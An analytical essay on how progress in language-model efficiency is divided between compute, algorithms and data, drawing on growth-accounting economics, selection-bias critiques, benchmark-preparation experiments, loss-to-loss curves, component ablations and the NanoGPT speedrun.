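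The 2024 study's formula has separate rates of progress for parameters and for tokens, but the rate for tokens is not a reliable upper limit on what better text contributed. Better text might also let a smaller model reach the same loss, in which case some of its benefit would appear under parameters. The split is also unstable. Ho writes in an essay for Epoch AI that most of the progress in the study came from more efficient use of data, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of it to parameters. The total was much more stable than the split, which Ho considers weak evidence.

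### The same problem in economics

Economists have a similar problem when they measure growth. In 1957 Robert Solow calculated how much of the growth in American output could be explained by growth in labour and capital, and attributed the rest, now called the Solow residual, to technical change. If statisticians measure labour only in hours worked, the extra output from better-educated workers goes into the residual. In the same way, if a study of AI progress measures data only in tokens, gains from better text are counted as algorithmic progress.

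Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, objected that calling the residual "Technical Progress" did not explain it. They proposed that it would almost disappear if economists measured inputs and outputs accurately, and they tested this on the private economy of the United States from 1945 to 1965. With conventional measurements, output grew by 3.49 per cent a year and inputs by 1.83 per cent. They then made a series of corrections, each added to the ones before it:

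| Corrections made so far | Growth of the residual, per cent a year | Share of output growth explained by inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 52.4% |
| Better weights for combining goods and inputs | 1.49 | 54.3% |
| Better price indexes for buildings and equipment | 1.41 | 61.0% |
| How intensively people and machines worked | 0.96 | 71.6% |
| Differences between kinds of capital | 0.58 | 82.7% |
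| Differences between kinds of labour | 0.10 | 96.7% |

The last correction most closely resembles the problem of data quality. Jorgenson and Griliches divided male workers by years of schooling and weighted each group's hours by its relative pay. In 1939, men who had completed four years of college earned nearly twice the average per hour, and men with at most four years of elementary school earned half the average. With this weighting, measured labour grew faster than hours as the workforce became better educated, so the residual shrank.

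The economist Edward Denison disputed their result, arguing that productivity had driven growth, and within five years Jorgenson and Griliches had revised their study and given productivity a much larger share (Ramey, *The Evolution of the Measurement of Productivity*, 2021). The original figure also depended on the period. When the period began in 1953 instead of 1945, the corrected inputs explained 79.2 per cent of growth and the residual was 0.72 per cent a year. In *A Perspective on What We Know About the Sources of Productivity Growth* (2001), Griliches wrote that they had "explained" all of the residual away, and that much was still unexplained once Denison had corrected their "overreaching".

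So better measurement of inputs can shrink a residual considerably, but this does not show that the whole residual is unmeasured quality. Economists could also use wages to measure the quality of labour independently of the output they were trying to explain, whereas tokens have no equivalent measure. Most web text has no price, and the price of an expert's written answer depends mainly on the cost of the expert's time, which may have little to do with how much the answer improves a model.

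### When better-equipped developers have better everything

Even a stable total may be wrong, because larger budgets, better recipes and better corpora arrived over the same years, and at any one time the developers with the most compute may also have the best engineers and the best text. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the compute of notable models grew so regularly, by 4.1 times a year, that gains that seem to come with time may come from growing compute.

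The formula of Ho and colleagues assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year, so a university group in 2025 would be as efficient as Anthropic. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) instead lets each developer be better or worse than the average for its year, and examines how the estimates change if this hidden difference is correlated with the size of the training set.

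If developers with larger training sets also have better methods, a researcher who sees only the size of the training sets will attribute some of the methods' benefit to the extra tokens. Because training sets have grown over the years, the researcher will then attribute too much of the improvement over time to larger training sets and underestimate algorithmic progress. If developers with better methods use smaller training sets, the researcher will overestimate algorithmic progress. Whitfill proves this under mild assumptions for a simplified formula with only a token term.

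Both situations are plausible. A firm that is good at building large datasets is probably good at other things, but a firm whose methods already put it ahead of its rivals has less reason to pay for a larger training set. To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated results using the actual dates and dataset sizes from the study by Ho and colleagues, with a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year. The average estimate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between dataset size and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures seriously, because they depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

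The error may make progress look too fast, because the estimated rate of progress is *b*/β and the estimate of β appears to be too low. β was about 0.37 in experiments that kept the recipe fixed, but about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. Taken at face value, these figures imply that progress has been about nine times slower than they estimated. If the same correction applied to parameters, their estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023 would shrink to about threefold.

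Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. One difference probably matters a great deal: Ho and colleagues left the floor *E* out of their formula, so their β describes how fast the whole loss falls, while in the experiments β describes how fast the part above the floor falls. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, a tiny increase from 10 billion tokens lowers the whole loss of a very large model as if the exponent were only 0.07. At least part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.04 can therefore arise without any selection. Leaving out the floor should also shrink *b*, so the ratio of *b* to β would stay roughly the same. The ninefold correction is therefore weak evidence, although the general criticism stands.

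The criticism also applies to data quality, though Whitfill does not spell this out. The hidden difference between developers is anything that makes a token more useful, including better text. If the developers with the largest corpora also filter them best, the fit attributes some of the benefit of filtering to the number of tokens, which summaries of progress usually count as compute. These summaries can therefore count the largest developers' advantage in data quality as compute, even though they count quality improvements that spread across the field over time as algorithmic progress.

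*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) partly addresses this problem by measuring how capability rises with compute within a single family of models, such as Meta's LLaMA, whose members differ in size but share a training method and much of their training text. In the LLaMA family, capability on the paper's scale rises by 0.18 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and newer methods add 0.30 a year. Dividing the second number by the first gives 1.67, and *e*<sup>1.67</sup> is about 5, so the compute needed for a given capability falls about fivefold a year. Using the slope from the LLaMA 2 family instead gives a fourfold fall. Differences between developers can't distort these slopes, because each comes from one developer's models. But each family has few models, and the uncertainty intervals are wide, from 2 to 10 for LLaMA and from 1 to 10 for LLaMA 2.

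The paper also excludes models trained by distillation, because the compute used for the larger "teacher" model would not appear in the figures. This removes one kind of data improvement from the remainder. The remainder still includes better filtering, better mixtures of sources and new text by human experts, along with better algorithms.

### Ho's revised estimate

Ho accepts that Whitfill's argument is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 study. Ho's essay also collects the other estimates for language models. Their central values are mostly between 3-fold and 20-fold a year, with error bars extending from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The 2024 study's interval is now 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. Its original interval, a halving time of 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to about 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold a year, so updating the data has raised the upper limit tenfold.

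Ho's own best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The guess counts compute and improvements in both pretraining and post-training. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and says the guess might change from day to day.

A tenfold yearly gain is hard to explain by algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between them. DeepSeek-V3 encodes word order differently, uses a different form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer relates tokens to each other) and has a "mixture of experts" design that uses only part of the model for each token. Ho doubts that such changes add up to a factor of a million, and objects to the term "algorithmic progress" for this reason. The essay proposes two other explanations: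 better data, and a few algorithms whose benefits grow with compute.

Ho thinks both explanations are important but isn't convinced that either is large enough. Models kept improving in the year before the essay although training compute grew little. This favours data, because algorithms that help only at larger scale don't explain it well. However, studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, which counts against data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, which collects this research, now lists data quality with algorithms and training techniques among the gains "often called algorithmic progress".

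### Millidge's comparisons of finished models

Ho finds Beren Millidge's case for data the most persuasive. It rests largely on comparisons between models, mainly Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) and Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025). Millidge says that the two have practically the same architecture and training setup, yet Qwen3 performs far better, and that matching it with Llama 2's kind of data would take many orders of magnitude more compute. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of machine-written mathematics, computer code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge likens the change to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores during the twentieth century, and to the difference between an untaught child and one whose parents have prepared them for a particular exam since birth.

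If the architecture barely changed, it can't explain much of the difference, but several other things did change. Millidge acknowledges that Qwen3's corpus was larger as well as better targeted, and a larger corpus means more compute for a model of the same size. Qwen3 also went through newer forms of post-training, which combine new tasks with new methods of learning from them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving checkable tasks, needs both a supply of problems and an algorithm that can learn from the rewards, so the credit is harder to divide between them. Millidge still attributes the success of reinforcement learning partly to data, because better-trained base models began to solve enough problems to earn some reward.

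Qwen3's lead over Llama 2 on exams may partly reflect how well its training corpus suits the tests. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008 or the history of internet spam, which go untested because few people care about them. If so, a different set of tests would show a smaller gap.

Millidge's second example is Phi, a series of small Microsoft models trained largely on carefully selected and machine-written text. These models did much better than others of similar size and compute. This is better evidence than the Qwen3 comparison because size and compute, the two most important quantities, are roughly constant. But it still compares whole models rather than data alone. As Ho notes, the usual figures for training compute also leave out the larger model that wrote the synthetic text, so part of the apparent efficiency gain is uncounted compute.

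Millidge also argues that a model the size of GPT-4 would do much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark if it were trained on GPT-3's corpus, even a version enlarged to the necessary length. This comparison would isolate the effect of data, since only the corpus differs, but probably nobody has trained such a model, so the size of the effect is unknown. AI companies' spending on expert-written data shows that they expect it to help, but not how much it helps compared with everything else they buy.

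Some people who shared this view have since moderated it. The forum user who reposted Millidge's essay "Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress" later called its title an overstatement. This user now thinks that data probably explains a non-trivial part of progress, but that compute has been the main driver. In 2025, Millidge saw signs that algorithms were beginning to contribute more, including new forms of attention at DeepSeek and a new optimizer called Muon.

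*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, treats data as a separate category. According to the essay, better data almost certainly improves the best models' benchmark scores, and so reduces the compute they need, but the size of the effect is unknown. Its one worked example compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and nanochat from a carefully filtered collection of educational pages.

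In the essay's guess, the factor of 600 is the product of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data. The first two make each operation cheaper without reducing the number of operations, so a study that measured progress in FLOP would find only the remaining factor of 40. Under this split, data accounts for 56 per cent of that 40 on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 20 for algorithms and 2 for data would fit the same two training runs equally well, but data's share would be 19 per cent.

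## Why the choice of test changes how much credit data gets

Nanochat matches GPT-2 on one set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. If the models were instead tested on predicting text from the kind of web pages GPT-2 learned from, nanochat might do worse than GPT-2, and the estimated gain from better data would shrink or disappear. Compute-equivalent gains always depend on the test, and gains from data especially so, because changing the corpus changes which skills the model is trained on.

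### Loss is relative to a text

To measure a model's loss, researchers need a text for it to predict, and a model does better on text that resembles its training corpus. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, trained Llama models with 417 million parameters on three different corpora, and compared them after about 8 billion tokens each. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages that a classifier rated as educational, C4 of web pages cleaned by simple rules, and the Pile of many curated collections, here without the copyrighted ones. They then measured loss on unseen text from five corpora, including these three, and on the correct answers to questions from five benchmarks. These are some of the results:

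| Training corpus | Loss on Pile text | Loss on FineWeb-Edu text | Average loss on five texts | Average loss on benchmark answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.89 | 2.90 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | 2.75 | 3.32 | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 4.05 | 3.29 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

Ranking the corpora by each model's loss on unseen text from its own corpus doesn't show which corpus is better, because some text is easier to predict. The Pile would rank first with a loss of 2.75, followed by FineWeb-Edu with 2.90 and C4 with 3.17, but a corpus that repeated a single sentence would rank above all three.

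Testing every model on the same text solves that problem but favours whichever corpus is closest to the test text. The Pile model leads the FineWeb-Edu model by 1.14 on Pile text and trails it by 0.42 on FineWeb-Edu text. Averaging over several texts doesn't fix this, because the ranking still depends on which texts are included. The Pile model has the best average over all five texts, but without the Pile text the FineWeb-Edu model is ahead (3.50 against 3.57, where lower is better).

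The FineWeb-Edu model is far ahead on the benchmark answers, but more than two thirds of its lead over the Pile model comes from MMLU, whose exam questions suit a model trained on educational pages. The C4 model is best on two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and PIQA, which cover everyday situations and physical common sense.

Ho and colleagues tested models on Wikipedia and newspaper articles. If a developer adds a lot of mathematics and computer code to a corpus, the model may become much more useful without predicting those articles any better, and their method would capture little of the improvement. The choice of test text can also make newer models look better than they are. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published perplexity series uses text from the company's own codebase. Training on more code would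 therefore probably lower the measured perplexity.

Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer but harder predictions, so two models can predict a text equally well and still differ in loss per token. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists this among the reasons scores from different developers are hard to compare. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared tokenizers, they divided the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every tokenizer.

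### Training for the test

Benchmarks can exaggerate a skill that loss on newspaper articles can miss, because developers choose their training data with such tests in mind. The well-prepared child in Millidge's comparison has never seen the actual exam questions but has practised many like them. Higher benchmark scores need not reflect an equal rise in general ability, just as the rise in IQ scores known as the Flynn effect need not reflect an equal rise in intelligence.

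Such practice is different from leakage, where the test questions themselves get into the training data and the model can memorise the answers. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) makes this distinction, and calls heavy practice on the tested type of task "biased overtraining". Developers can check for leakage. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. But a training set can pass this check and still consist entirely of tasks like those in the test.

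Training a model on mathematics problems makes it more useful to someone who wants it to solve such problems. But researchers are misled if they take the higher score as evidence that the model is more capable in general, or that its developer has found a more efficient way to train.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried to find out how much of newer models' advantage comes from training on data relevant to the test task. Most developers don't publish their corpora, so the researchers couldn't check how much of this training each model had already had. Instead, they gave every model the same extra training on task-relevant data and compared them again.

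They collected 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those from before and after November 2023. The main tests were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Around November 2023, developers began to describe methods that bring pretraining closer to such tests. Some mixed instructions and example answers into the corpus. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their text to resemble question answering, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of sources by how well trial models did on benchmarks.

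To compare models at equal compute, the researchers fitted this formula:

*A* = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*Z* + *r*

*A* is accuracy, *C* is training compute, *r* is the score a model would get by guessing, and *c* is the compute at which models start to beat *r*. *Z* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at the same compute. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Most studies would count an advantage like this as algorithmic progress.

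The researchers then fine-tuned every model, training it a little further on a small, specialised dataset. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks (30 million tokens), and for GSM8K about 600,000 worked mathematics problems (200 million tokens). Each model's pretraining corpus, by comparison, had at least 300 billion tokens. Yet after fine-tuning, the newer models had no significant advantage on either test, and on MMLU they scored half a point lower than the older ones. Many older models had risen from chance level to well above it, while the newer ones had gained little.

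Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the advantage by fine-tuning copies of the older models. The copies led the originals by slightly more than newer models had led older ones. Fine-tuning both groups again removed the lead.

Changing the form of the questions had a similar effect. In a multiple-choice test, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. In a cloze test, it sees only the question, and the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation counts as its answer. Newer models had no significant advantage on ARC and HellaSwag, which are normally run as cloze tests. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Their lead on MMLU vanished when the researchers ran it as a cloze test. So newer models seem to have become better at multiple-choice questions, without necessarily knowing more.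 The results also suggest that leaked questions are unlikely to explain much of their lead.

Later work supports the distinction between knowing a fact and producing it in the format of a test. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks a model's performance on the same facts during training. The model became competent at completing factual sentences after 70,000 training steps and at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, but could not reliably judge whether a statement was true until the third stage of pretraining.

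Equal preparation also makes progress look slower. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best accuracy that any model had reached at each level of compute, once for the older models and once for all models. The area between the two curves measures progress since November 2023, and after equal preparation it was a sixth as large. Before equal preparation, Qwen 1.5, whose developers included instruction data in pretraining, looked far better than Llama 2 and the older Pythia models. Afterward, all three families improved with compute in much the same way. This gives some support to the idea that Qwen3 owes part of its lead over Llama 2 to practice, although Qwen3 is a later model and the result may not apply to it.

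The same doubt applies to research on data quality, where researchers usually judge a corpus by the benchmark scores of models trained on it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that DCLM-Baseline, the best corpus in one data-selection competition, came from a filter that favoured pages resembling a popular post-training dataset. Part of its apparent quality may come from preparing models for the benchmarks.

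### What the adjustment may wrongly remove

Equal preparation is a sensible way to find out whether newer models get more general ability out of each unit of compute. But it measures the contribution of data poorly, because it cancels out differences in practice, and practice is a form of data. Suppose a developer buys thousands of worked mathematics problems and its model learns to solve such problems. Data caused the improvement, but if researchers fine-tune older models on 600,000 similar problems, those models acquire much of the same ability and the improvement disappears from the comparison. This happens whether the developer's model had learned a question format or some real mathematics.

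The method also relies on diminishing returns. Some models had practised a great deal before the experiment, so fine-tuning makes all of them equally prepared only if it continues until further practice stops helping. Older models caught up, which is some evidence that the fine-tuning continued long enough.

Fine-tuning could also have closed the gap by making the newer models worse. With the standard settings, scores fell for the Qwen 2 models and four other newer models, so the researchers had to fine-tune these more gently. As a check, they used the best of five learning rates (how much each training step changes the parameters) for each newer model and left the older models' settings unchanged. The newer models' advantage on MMLU was still only half a point.

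Results on harder benchmarks are less clear-cut. With equal preparation, newer models' lead vanished on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on MuSR, a reasoning test, but it shrank by only 19 per cent on MMLU Pro and 33 per cent on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark. The researchers suspect that their practice questions suited these last two tests less well, since most had four options and MMLU Pro questions have ten. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. Another possible explanation is that newer models really are somewhat better at hard problems.

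Comparing models at equal compute can hide progress too, because newer models tend to be smaller and to train on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, closely matches Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, at similar compute. The Chinchilla law with the refitted constants predicts a worse loss for Llama 3 8B, 2.02 compared with 1.96. A model with the best balance of parameters and tokens would need only about 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to reach 2.02, less than a fifth of the compute used to train Llama 3 8B. If the two models are equally good, something other than compute improved by a factor of about six. That figure is rough, because Llama 3 8B has nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter and the law hasn't been tested at such a high ratio. It also doesn't show whether the improvement came from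 better text or a better recipe.

### A fingerprint of the corpus

Researchers can also plot a model's loss on one text against its loss on another text, or on the answers to a benchmark. Both losses fall as the model trains, so the points trace a curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that these curves generally follow a simple formula:

*L*<sub>y</sub> ≈ *K*(*L*<sub>x</sub> − *E*<sub>x</sub>)<sup>κ</sup> + *E*<sub>y</sub>

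*L*<sub>x</sub> and *L*<sub>y</sub> are the two losses. *E*<sub>x</sub> and *E*<sub>y</sub> are the lowest losses a model trained on the given corpus could reach on each test, and *K* and κ are fitted constants.

They examined more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training) to see what moves the curve. Changing the model's size, the optimizer settings or the length of text the model takes in at once made practically no difference. Changing the tokenizer or replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, usually moved the curve only slightly. Changing the corpus moved it a lot, and even removing duplicates from the Pile shifted it a little.

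Changing the training corpus from the Pile to FineWeb-Edu affected the average loss on benchmark answers much more than changing the architecture did. The new corpus lowered the loss by 0.64 for the Llama model and by 0.82 for a Mamba model of about the same size, while the two architectures differed by at most 0.16 on any one corpus.

So a better optimizer can help a model reach a given loss with less compute, but at that loss the model does about as well on other texts and tasks as one trained with the old optimizer. The position of the curve may therefore reveal differences in training text, even when developers have published nothing about it. If two models have the same loss on a common text and one does much better on tasks, they probably learned from different kinds of text. Someone could compare a series of older and newer base models this way. Movement along one curve would suggest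 more compute, more text of the same kind or a better recipe, while a jump to another curve would suggest a different kind of text.

The fingerprint would miss some improvements in data. If a cleaner corpus lowered the loss on every text and task together, models could stay on the old curve, and the improvement would look like extra compute. A jump to a better curve may also only mean that the new corpus contains more practice for the tasks. The evidence comes mostly from small models that had only been pretrained. One possible exception is a method, mentioned by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, that adds layers gradually during training and changes how loss translates into accuracy without changing the corpus.

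### Capability gains at the same loss

Post-training widens the gap between loss and capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, so later reinforcement learning doesn't affect it.

For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), which attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. These scores appear to be from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, though Epoch AI itself lists o3 at 147. Models that don't reason at length before answering had been improving by about 6 points a year on this index, so a gain of 20 points or more is over three years' progress at that pace.

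A study based on pretraining loss would find almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3. One that compared benchmark scores with pretraining compute would find a large gain in efficiency and probably credit it to algorithms. Neither would credit data, although the reinforcement learning used to train o3 needs problems with checkable answers. Data doesn't explain the whole gain either, because reinforcement learning also needs its own compute, and o3, which reasons at length, uses more compute for each answer.

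*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) estimates how fast capability rises at a constant loss. It covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss as log-perplexity, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the finished model's index score from that loss and the finished model's release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so capability at fixed loss rose 52 per cent as fast (interval 35 to 75 per cent).

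The 6.9 points describe all 19 models and the 13.3 points only the leading ones. The two rates are therefore not parts of one total, and they do not show that 52 per cent of progress came from outside pretraining. The sample is also small. Restricting it to a single developer changed the estimate more than other variations did, though 52 per cent stayed within the error bars. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

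The choice of text mattered little here. Ivanov got similar results with three mixtures (web pages, computer code and miscellaneous text), all written after the models' training data ended. In the experiment on FineWeb-Edu, C4 and the Pile, by contrast, the choice of text reversed the ranking. A likely reason for the difference is that recent open-weight models train on broadly similar mixtures, whereas those three corpora were very different.

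Ivanov's estimate addresses an objection about progress outside pretraining, mainly in post-training. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues' curves suggest that pretraining data could contribute as well. If developers add worked problems and exam questions to the pretraining corpus, the base model may get better at the benchmarks in the index while its loss on ordinary web pages stays the same. Ivanov's fit would count that improvement as a gain at fixed perplexity.

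### One improvement, divided by four tests

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also trained slightly smaller Llama models, with 365 million parameters, on the same corpora. Their results let us see how the split of credit between model size and data depends on the test. Suppose a developer replaces the smaller model trained on the Pile with the larger model trained on FineWeb-Edu. The last two columns show how much of the fall in loss is due to the larger size and how much to the new corpus, calculated with Shapley values. A negative number means that the loss went up.

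| Test | Loss before | Loss after | Fall due to size | Fall due to corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu text | 3.41 | 2.90 | 0.085 | 0.425 |
| Pile text | 2.82 | 3.89 | 0.080 | −1.150 |
| Average of five texts | 3.49 | 3.58 | 0.085 | −0.175 |
| Benchmark answers | 5.02 | 4.04 | 0.330 | 0.650 |

Data gets 83 per cent of the credit when the models are tested on FineWeb-Edu text and 66 per cent on the benchmark answers. On Pile text and on the average of the five texts, the new corpus made the model worse, so only the increase in size counts as progress. The exact shares for size mean little, because the larger model has only 14 per cent more parameters and the gain from them is surprisingly large. But every row uses the same models and the same method of dividing credit, so the differences in data's share come entirely from the choice of test.

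Published accounts of progress can disagree for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues measured efficiency by loss and gave most of the credit to changes in the recipe and in the balance between model size and amount of text. Patel and Han used a set of benchmarks and gave most of the credit to data. Both findings could be correct, because better-chosen text can raise benchmark scores a great deal while barely lowering the loss on ordinary text.

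## Experiments that change one input and hold the other fixed

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model in their experiments on the same sample of the C4 corpus, using the same tokenizer, so differences in the text could not explain why one model needed less compute than another. Studies that fit curves to published models cannot rule out that explanation. But because Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the text, their experiments could not show what better text would have added. Other researchers have kept the training code fixed and changed the corpus, which measures the effect of data but not of algorithms.

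### Old parts in a modern transformer

The ablations used a tiny transformer with 3.6 million parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter. After reverting a component, the researchers retuned the learning rate and measured how much compute the model needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
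| Rescaling the signal before each layer | Rescaling it after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Recent learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

The researchers then built a "retro" transformer with the older version of everything in the table except the optimizer. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern model would be 3.55 times as efficient as this one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The 7.9-fold gain, where multiplication predicts 21.7, comes from the same kind of comparison with an LSTM as the old model. Gundlach and colleagues compare testing one old component in a modern model to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would probably run worse than a Model T did, because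 the rest of it doesn't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

Ablations of data probably have the same flaw. If a modern model does badly when trained on an old corpus, part of the reason may be that its settings suited a newer corpus.

The researchers borrowed estimates from other papers for three things they did not test: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for tokenizers. With these included, the total gain at small scale is about 76-fold, or 1/290 of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

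### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues explain this gap mainly by arguing that the transformer's advantage depends on scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute, *C*. The part of the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9 was proportional to *C*<sup>−0.093</sup> for the modern transformer, *C*<sup>−0.089</sup> for the retro one and *C*<sup>−0.067</sup> for the LSTM.

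The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the newer components help by a similar factor at any scale. The LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. To match the improvement a transformer gets from ten times the compute, an LSTM needs 10<sup>0.093/0.067</sup>, or about 24, times the compute. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, from single digits at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP to thousands at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

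At 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which the researchers take as the compute budget for 2023, moving from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Rebalancing parameters and tokens as Hoffmann and colleagues advised contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Together they multiply to about 3,360. The first two changes depend on scale, and they make up 88 per cent of the total when measured logarithmically.

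This is a very long extrapolation. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest transformer in the experiment took about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, some 65,000 times less than the budget for 2023. When the researchers held the losses at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed and varied the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent either way, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also admit that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. They calculated the factor of 3.7 from the Chinchilla law rather than measuring it, and they used the published constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues found to be wrong.

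### What remains for data

Dividing 22,000 by 3,360 leaves about 6.5, but this remainder is not a reliable measure of data's share. In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, the total was 6,930 instead of 3,360, which left 3.2. The remainder doubled when the researchers revised their fits, without any new evidence about data.

Besides data, the remainder includes the effects of tokenizers, errors in the fit and many small innovations that nobody tested. The errors alone could account for all of it. If the true total were 485, the remainder would be 45, and if it were 35,860, there would be no remainder. The 22,000 figure is itself uncertain by orders of magnitude.

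Some readers still attributed the remainder to data. In the discussion under a repost of Beren Millidge's essay, one commenter calculated that a naive reading of the first version would limit data's contribution to a factor of 3 over 11 years. The commenter doubted this reading because both totals are based on loss, and better data probably improves benchmark scores more than it improves loss. A co-author of the paper replied that the researchers do not claim that data makes up the gap, or that their results explain improvements in capability more broadly. The co-author thinks that many specific innovations have led to many specific improvements, and that it is hard to count them all in the same units.

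Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline, and two baselines can give different rates that are both correct. Suppose a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing the design. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of these models would rise by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, because the gap widens with compute. Relative to ordinary transformers, the models would have a constant twofold advantage, so their efficiency would not rise.

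Data's share also depends on the starting point. Suppose better text was worth a factor of 3. Alongside the 3,360-fold gain over LSTMs, that is 12 per cent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Measured from an early transformer with the old balance of parameters and tokens, the gain from the recipe is only 3.7 × 2.6, or about 10, and the same factor of 3 is a third of the combined gain. Part of the dispute over how much data matters may therefore come from different starting points, since Millidge was mostly comparing transformers with later transformers.

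### Speed contests on a fixed corpus

Open contests show more transparently what better recipes can do. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on unseen pages from FineWeb, a large corpus of cleaned web text. Every record comes with its code, so anyone can see what changed. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup on the same corpus.

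Much of this gain came from catching up with existing work. By METR's classification, techniques that entrants took directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and ideas that originated in the contest for 1.6. One of the new ideas was the Muon optimizer, which developers later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

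Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) treats the whole speedup as progress since 2019, because the contest started from a recipe much like GPT-2's. This gives a rate of about 1.6-fold a year. The scaling experiments imply nearly the same rate for models of that size, and both rates are well below the 2.8-fold a year of Ho and colleagues. Gundlach also estimated how many operations each record took, using AI models to help read the logs. Nearly all of the speedup came from doing fewer operations, and only a factor of about 1.1 came from doing them faster.

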